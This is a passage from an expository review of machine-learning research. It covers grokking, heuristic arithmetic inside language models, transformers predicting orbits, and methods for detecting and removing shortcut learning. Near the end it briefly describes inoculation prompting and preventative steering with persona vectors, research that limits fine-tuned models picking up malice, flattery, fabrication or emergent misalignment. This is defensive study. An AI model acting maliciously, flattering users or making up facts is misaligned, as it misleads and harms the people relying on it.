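In lazy training, the gradients ∇f(w₀, x) act as fixed features set by the random starting weights, and training only adjusts how much each one contributes to the output. This can fit the training set, but it generalises badly if the random features do not suit the task. On this account, grokking happens when the network later changes the features themselves.

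Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, because tiny changes to the weights can then fit the data. Kumar and colleagues varied this constant in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The delay shrank steadily as they reduced the constant, and it vanished at 0.15. Reducing the constant also removed a delay that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had produced on handwritten digits in *Omnigrok* by enlarging the starting weights. Large starting weights also make training lazy, which would explain why they cause a delay.

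Kumar and colleagues also obtained grokking on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The weights grew overall during training, so grokking does not require them to shrink.

Networks trained with cross-entropy often fail to generalise without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace this failure to rounding errors. When all training answers are right, scaling up every score by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answer. They found that the gradient increasingly points in this direction, so the scores keep growing.

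Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 0.00000004 to 1 gives exactly 1. If a network chooses between two answers and scores the right one 17 higher, the wrong one's probability is about e^(−17), or 0.00000004. Rounding then makes the right answer's probability exactly 1, so the computed loss and the gradient for the right answer are both exactly zero. If this happens on enough training examples, learning stops before the network finds the general procedure.

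Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the numerical precision used to calculate probabilities from the scores. Networks improved for longer with 64 bits and stalled sooner with 16. The researchers also replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows only linearly for positive scores. With this change, networks that had been stuck at chance on addition modulo 113 grokked without weight decay.

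In another test, they removed the part of each gradient g that points along the weights θ:

g − ((θ·g)/(θ·θ))θ

This stops training from simply scaling up the weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

The experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Weight decay | Overall size of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
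| Nanda and colleagues, addition mod 113 | Yes | Falls | Generalises after a delay |
| The same without regularisation | No | Not reported here | Does not generalise |
| Kumar and colleagues, addition mod 23, squared error | No | Rises | Generalises after a delay |
| Prieto and colleagues, addition mod 113, altered loss | No | Rises | Generalises after a delay |

Weights therefore do not have to shrink, and weight decay is only one way to keep training from getting stuck. Squared error is another, because it penalises scores that overshoot their target. This may be why Kumar and colleagues did not need weight decay. The rounding account does not replace the other two, because it explains what stops a network from reaching the procedure but not what makes the procedure preferable to the stored answers.

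Changing features may not be necessary for delayed generalisation either. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, where the features are fixed. They also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs, which presumably make memorising easier. Conversely, when Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own input, training and test accuracy rose together. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

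The long delay seems to come from particular settings, and researchers can often remove it. *Position* treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point and recommends smaller starting weights or larger targets. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes networks whose structure leaves less freedom to memorise.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

In grokking experiments, the network has either a memorised table of answers or a general procedure. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation of grokking relies on there being nothing in between. Language models trained on ordinary text seem to do arithmetic with something in between.

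Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different prompt and checked how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 hidden units per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation.

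Many of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. No single unit determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose one unit raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those from 140 to 160. The only result that all three raise is 158.

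Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one type of pattern. A lookup table with one unit per addition would need far more units, since there are 501,501 ways to add two non-negative whole numbers with a result of at most 1,000. The patterns also don't amount to the method taught at school, which works for numbers of any length.

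Removing all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums that fit the pattern, and by less on other sums. The researchers then removed units for the patterns that a particular sum fits. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of units for other patterns. The units therefore help produce the answers to sums that fit their patterns.

On average, the sums the model got wrong fitted more of the relevant patterns than the sums it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of patterns. But the units' total push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker for the sums it got wrong.

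Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training. In the copy from step 23,000, the earliest that was good at arithmetic, the patterns already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance. The model gradually gained more of the final patterns until training ended at step 143,000, with no sign of a sudden switch like the one in grokking.

A network whose individual units respond to simple patterns can still follow a general procedure. In Nanda and colleagues' network, most units respond to a simple repeating pattern, and the procedure lies in how the network combines their outputs. Llama3-8B's errors strengthen the evidence that it lacks a complete procedure. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of pattern themselves, and their models read numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, which makes digit-by-digit methods hard to use. The models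 had to answer immediately, so these results do not show how newer models calculate when they can write out their working.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) avoids part of this problem by starting from the task instead of the units. It lists possible explanations in advance, including the correct rule for comparing quantities, and tests which one best predicts the model's answers. It then changes the model's internal activity to see which explanation still holds. As the title indicates, heuristics were the better explanation in this task too.

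### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also perform one task almost perfectly and fail to use the underlying principle in another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, only to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

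Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict this force, to see whether it would build on the law. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions alone do not determine the force. The researchers therefore included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. A model that used Newton's law could work out the remaining values from the changing distance.

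The model's predictions were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. It found a different formula each time, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. When they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law for every sample.

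A search of this kind will return some formula even for predictions that follow no simple law, so the five strange formulas do not mean that the model contains five laws of gravity. A broader test supports the main finding. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on 100 small data sets, each based on a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Training on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, did not help.

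Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict moves well without representing the full state of the game. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The models had kept the information they needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest.

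A model can similarly predict orbits without learning about forces. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and continuing an ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will go. A model that does this has a general rule for orbits but not one for forces. As with the comparison of digits, whether it has "learned the rule" depends on which questions we want it to answer.

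Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the model. Their setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens with random starting vectors, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It learned this poorly. A simple readout of position from the trained vectors explained only 86% of the variation, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the model could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

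Liu and colleagues instead gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its training inputs, which kept small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model received. With a long history, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. With only the current and previous positions, it developed an internal representation of the force.

The mathematics suggests why. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

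2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

Two points are too few to determine an ellipse by geometry alone, so a model that sees only two needs the acceleration, which gravity sets. Limiting the history removed the easier solution of fitting an ellipse to past points, much as moving the stars and moons around would have made location useless for telling them apart.

This counters the claim that a transformer cannot find Newton's law from orbits, but the researchers had to know which information to withhold. The sun also has the same mass in all the simplified orbits they describe. If its mass varied, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' data, the model could not work out the strength of the sun's pull from two positions and would again need a longer history.

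## Finding and removing shortcuts

Liu and colleagues stopped their model from fitting ellipses by withholding most of the past positions. They could do this because they knew which easier solution to block. A developer who doesn't know which cue a model relies on has to find it first, and each way of finding it requires some other knowledge.

### Detecting an unknown cue

A network that follows a cue makes most of its mistakes where the cue misleads, so those mistakes can help reveal the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a method called Just Train Twice that uses these mistakes. It trains a weak first model, collects the training items that this model gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. The first model has to be weak because a network that has memorised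 its training set makes no mistakes there. The method needs only the right answers, but it doesn't identify the cue, and its list of errors may include mislabelled or merely difficult items.

Another method groups images by what the network seems to look at. It first makes a heatmap for each image by passing the network's output score back through the layers. Each unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution, until every pixel has one. The similarity between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is

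exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A clustering program then sorts the heatmaps into groups, and a person inspects each group to work out what its images have in common. This method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, doesn't need a list of suspected cues, but it needs someone who can recognise one.

Delzer and Bender tested the clustering method on image sets whose main cue they already knew. When the cue was the brightness of the background, the clusters matched it almost perfectly. When the cue was how opaque a watermark was, the method picked out 30 unsmiling faces as having the bolder watermark, but only six of them did. The method failed completely when the cue was gender in portraits, often grouping the pictures by background colour instead. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand.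 Someone who didn't know the cue might not have drawn the same ones.

Heatmaps can also mislead. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feature salience* that the importance a heatmap assigns to a feature depends on how salient the feature is, not on how much it reveals about the answer.

A more detailed method scores individual units. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, made a heatmap for each unit just before the last layer and measured how much of its highlighted area fell on the cue:

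score = average over images of (highlighted pixels on the cue / all highlighted pixels)

If a unit highlights 100 pixels and 80 of them lie on the cue, it scores 0.8 for that image. Calculating the score requires a mask that marks the cue in every image, so researchers must already suspect a cue before they can use this method to locate it inside a network.

They applied the score to photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared in nearly half of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. The units' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8, and disconnecting those above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch only from 37% to 40%. Many other units responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others. Removing a cue can also damage the features the network is meant to use. When the researchers removed connections throughout the network that it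 used for images with patches, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%.

Editing the input gives more direct evidence that a model relies on a shortcut. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital records showed each of 16 diseases for which the patient's gender should not matter. They changed one gender word and kept the clinical evidence the same, so whenever the answer changed, one of the two answers had to be wrong. Between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers changed, depending on the disease. However, the researchers had to suspect gender before they could run this test.

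A generative model can make the edits even when nobody has guessed which cue the classifier uses. It alters an image slightly until the classifier changes its answer, and a person then judges whether the right answer has changed too. For example, if a smile classifier switches to "smiling" after an edit that made a watermark bolder but left the face unsmiling, it was relying on the watermark. The method requires a person who can answer the original question reliably.

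### Balancing the groups

Once developers know the cue, they can divide the training data into groups by cue and answer. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. Discarding images until every group is as small as the smallest helped on the CelebA portraits, but it would leave only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. Developers can instead keep every image and draw from each group equally often.

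Equal representation does not guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the emphasis during training. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g for a network with parameters θ, the method looks for

min over θ of (max over g of L_g(θ))

Sagawa and colleagues do this by keeping a weight q_g for each group, starting with equal weights. Each step has three parts:

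1. Draw an example from a group g and calculate its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network with the gradient of ℓ multiplied by q_g.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and η is 1. After one update for each group, their weights move from 0.5 each to 0.29 and 0.71. Training then focuses on the second group until that group's loss comes down.

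Like other ways of weighting the loss, this works less well when the network can memorise the training set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the network could fit the data, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping early. The worst-group accuracies on new Waterbirds images were:

| Training | Ordinary loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits every training image | 60.0% | 76.9% |
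| With a strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Limiting how closely the network could fit the training data made ordinary training worse and group DRO better. When the network can't memorise every exception, ordinary training gives up accuracy on the rare groups because they hardly affect the average loss, but group DRO prevents this.

Accuracy on small groups still tends to be lower on new images than in training. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the largest group, which has about 3,500 images. With the weight penalty in place, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

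On Waterbirds, after a wider search over settings, ordinary training reached 63.7%, drawing equally from each group reached 88.0%, and group DRO reached 91.4%. Most of the gain came from balancing the groups. But on the MNLI sentence pairs, drawing equally from each group reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training (66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network to avoid the shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often unnecessary. Their method, deep feature reweighting, first trains a network in the ordinary way, so the network learns the shortcut. It then discards the last layer, freezes everything below it, and fits a new last layer on a small balanced set of images that the network has not trained on. They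 repeated the last step with ten different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They also added a penalty on the weights to reduce the new layer's reliance on unnecessary features.

They compared the result on Waterbirds with several other methods:

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
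| Balanced subset of the training data | Training and choosing settings | 89.1% | Not given |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Retrained last layer | Held-back images only | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The averages are weighted to match the training set, where the background is a useful clue, so a network that ignores the background loses a few points. The gains are harder to compare than the final scores because ordinary training did much better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The retrained layer gained 18 points over ordinary training, while group DRO had gained nearly 28 over its own, lower starting point.

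Retraining the last layer can only work if the layers below already supply the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained on the usual mixture scored 73.8% on its worst group with the original backgrounds and 93.7% on grey. Another, trained with no birds on the unusual background, went from 38.4% to 94.0%. A network trained only on birds against grey did hardly better, at 95.5%. So the networks that relied on the background had also learned to recognise the birds.

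The researchers found that a network's score for a class was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a landbird subtracts 2, while water adds 3 and land subtracts 3. A waterbird on land scores 2 − 3 = −1 and a landbird on water scores −2 + 3 = 1, so the network gets both wrong. Changing the output bias can't correct both, because it shifts the two scores equally and the landbird's stays higher. Halving the weight on the background changes the scores to 0.5 and −0.5, so the network gets both right.

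In this example, the fault lies entirely in the last layer, and changing that layer repairs it. The new layer uses waterbird features the network had already learned and adds no new ones, much as a small update brought out mathematical ability in language models. When Frankle and colleagues trained only the last layer on top of random features, they got very low accuracy on ImageNet, so the features in the earlier layers do matter.

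The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may already have learned some of the necessary features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The bottom half always indicated the answer. When the digit also did so in 95% or 99% of training images, networks given a new last layer could use the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always indicated the answer, the original networks scored 0% on images with a misleading digit. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did much less well when the task was to tell cars from trucks. A strong enough shortcut can therefore keep a network from learning the intended feature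 properly, which a new last layer can't fix.

Retraining the last layer also leaves the cue inside the network. In Le and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 46% to 82%, but the average cue score of the units the layer used barely changed (0.45 before, 0.42 after). On the skin images, the new layer used only 20% of its inputs, yet the average score again stayed the same. The better answers came from a new combination of mixed units, rather than simply from discarding the units that detect the cue.

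Retraining only a network's last layer can leave a shortcut partly in place. When shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary ImageNet network classified 21.4% of images by shape. After Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with altered textures, the share rose to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

### Giving the shortcut a place of its own

Some methods let training use the shortcut but keep it in a separate component, which developers remove afterwards. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a small model that sees only the cue. They then freeze it and train the main model together with it, combining their probabilities:

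p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p and b are the probabilities that the main model and the cue-only model give to the possible answers, and softmax rescales the products of p and b so that they add up to 1. The loss depends on p̂, but training changes only the main model, which then answers new items without the cue-only model.

The data set with coloured ink shows why this helps. Among the 900 blue items, 890 have the answer "yes", so the cue-only model gives "yes" a probability of 98.9%. While the main model gives both answers equal probability, the combined probability is also 98.9%. The 890 blue "yes" items then each push the score up by their error of 0.011, and the ten blue "no" items each push it down by their error of 0.989. Both totals are 9.9, so they cancel. The same happens with red ink, so training doesn't push the main model to learn anything about colour. However, every item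 pushes a weight on the difference between the two numbers in the right direction. The 20 exceptions contribute half of the total error, although they make up only 2% of the data.

If the cue-only model received no input, it could learn only how common each answer is, and log b would be an output bias. For visual questions, Clark and colleagues gave it the type of question but not the picture. On the version of the data where the most common answers differ between training and testing, their method raised accuracy by 12 points, compared with 3 for earlier work. It also gained 9 points on a reading test with distracting sentences added to the passages.

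The formula assumes that, for a given answer, the cue is independent of everything else in the input. In one artificial data set, a second marker revealed when the cue was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the cue-only model in those cases, so when used alone it was biased against the cue's answer, giving it a probability of 22.5% when one third would have been correct. The researchers fixed this by multiplying log b by a trained factor g(x), which lets the main model adjust the cue's weight for each item. The average probability then came to 34.5%.

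That freedom lets the main model set g(x) to zero and learn the shortcut cue itself, which sometimes happened. An added penalty discouraged this, but the researchers chose its strength on the test set because they had no other data in which the cue was misleading, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to language models, using an instruction instead of a cue-only model. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues introduced one version in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in English but still wrote in capitals. Because the instruction already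 made Spanish likely, training put little pressure on the model to use Spanish in general. The method also reduced emergent misalignment and subliminal learning.

This method requires developers to know and describe the unwanted behaviour, and the original model has to respond to the description. Prompts may also still trigger the behaviour after training. For example, a model trained to write Spanish when told to may well do so again if a user's prompt resembles the training instruction.

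Preventative steering uses a vector instead of words. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in *Persona Vectors* (2025), using vectors for traits such as malice, flattery and making up facts. They added a trait's vector to the model's internal activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. It may seem odd to push a model towards malice to keep it from becoming malicious, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the training data favour a total shift s in the internal vectors, and developers supply v. Training then only has to find the remainder,

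Δ = s − v

and Δ is all that stays in the model when v is gone. If v equals s, nothing remains. If v is half of s, half of the shift remains, and if v is too large, the model ends up shifted the other way. This calculation assumes that training reaches exactly the total shift it favours, which real fine-tuning need not do.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, preventative steering limited the unwanted traits while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Subtracting the vector after training also reduced the traits, but tended to damage those abilities more. The subtraction has to be applied whenever the model is used and affects everything it does, whereas preventative steering is applied only during training. Preventative steering still requires a vector for the right trait.

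### A comparison with very few exceptions

Most of these methods had plenty of labelled images in the Waterbirds tests. Delzer and Bender compared repairs with fewer. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each rare group, and they used another two per rare group to choose settings. They tested the repairs on nine data sets, including portraits, tissue samples and artificial squares, and started every repair from the same trained networks.

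Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods that use explanations of the network's behaviour. One calculates a direction v, of length 1, along which the network's internal vectors vary with the cue. It then replaces each internal vector h with

h − (v·h)v + (v·z)v

where z is the average vector for images without the cue. Every image now has the same component along v, so that component can act only as a bias. Another method leaves h alone and adds a penalty for outputs that change along v. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, edits images until the network changes its answer. It adds those whose correct answer has not changed to the training set, which creates new exceptions to the shortcut.

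Averaged over the nine data sets, with correct group labels for the methods that need them, the results were:

| Repair | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Retrained last layer | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the cue direction | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalty on the cue direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Training on edited images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

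Last-layer retraining, the best method on Waterbirds, came last here. In most cases it had only 32 images to learn from, taken from the original training set. The networks had usually memorised them, so the loss was already near zero and the last layer hardly changed. On pictures of ovarian follicles, the method had 372 images, which the network did not yet classify perfectly, and mean accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. This shows how much the method depends on exceptions the network has not already memorised. The comparison also put group DRO at a disadvantage, because the researchers applied it to trained networks instead of using it from the start of training.

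The success of the edited images also needs qualification. The researchers used a second network trained on balanced data instead of a human judge, which gave the method information that a developer with only the biased data would lack. Bender had also led the method's original development. On one set of tissue samples, the method did not help. Mean accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers could not find out why.

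### Labels, settings and further cues

Group labels are often the hardest requirement to meet. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that correcting such faults in medical models can require experts to do a great deal of labelling. When Delzer and Bender tried to get the labels by clustering heatmaps, they got usable ones for only five of the nine data sets, and most repairs then worked less well.

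Kirichenko and colleagues point out that in virtually all work on spurious correlations, even methods that train without group labels need them for choosing settings. Developers can use scores on group-labelled data to see which version of a model avoids the shortcut, so a method tuned this way benefits from group labels that may not be mentioned in its description. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such data should also train on it.

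With very few labelled exceptions, the outcome of tuning depends largely on chance. If a group has two images, one mistake changes its accuracy by 50 points and the mean over four groups by 12.5 points. The follicle pictures didn't have this two-image problem, but their held-back set was still small. The version of the cue-removal method that did best on that set scored 76.6% on the test, while a version that differed only in how it calculated the cue direction would have scored 81.1%.

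A network repaired for one cue can also still rely on another. Balancing hair colour against gender does not remove the correlation that seems to exist between background colour and hair colour in Delzer and Bender's portraits. Their tests measured only the cue they had chosen, so they could not show whether a repaired network had switched to another. Adding examples can even create a new cue, as when BERT learned from the sentences McCoy and colleagues added that passive sentences always meant "no".

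Sakib and colleagues tried to correct shortcuts without naming the cue. Their method reads which answer a language model favours at each layer. If the early and late layers agree and the preference grows, the method raises the score of that answer. If they agree but the preference does not grow, it sometimes lowers the score, and if the layers disagree, it does nothing. In effect, it adds an output bias that it chooses separately for each record. On the hospital records, this corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its right answers wrong. Much of the shortcut remained, since changing the gender word still altered 38.0% of the answers about hypertension, down from 53.5%. When the researchers applied the correction to every record instead of only the selected ones, the share of correct "yes" answers that became wrong rose from 0.1% to 6.4%.
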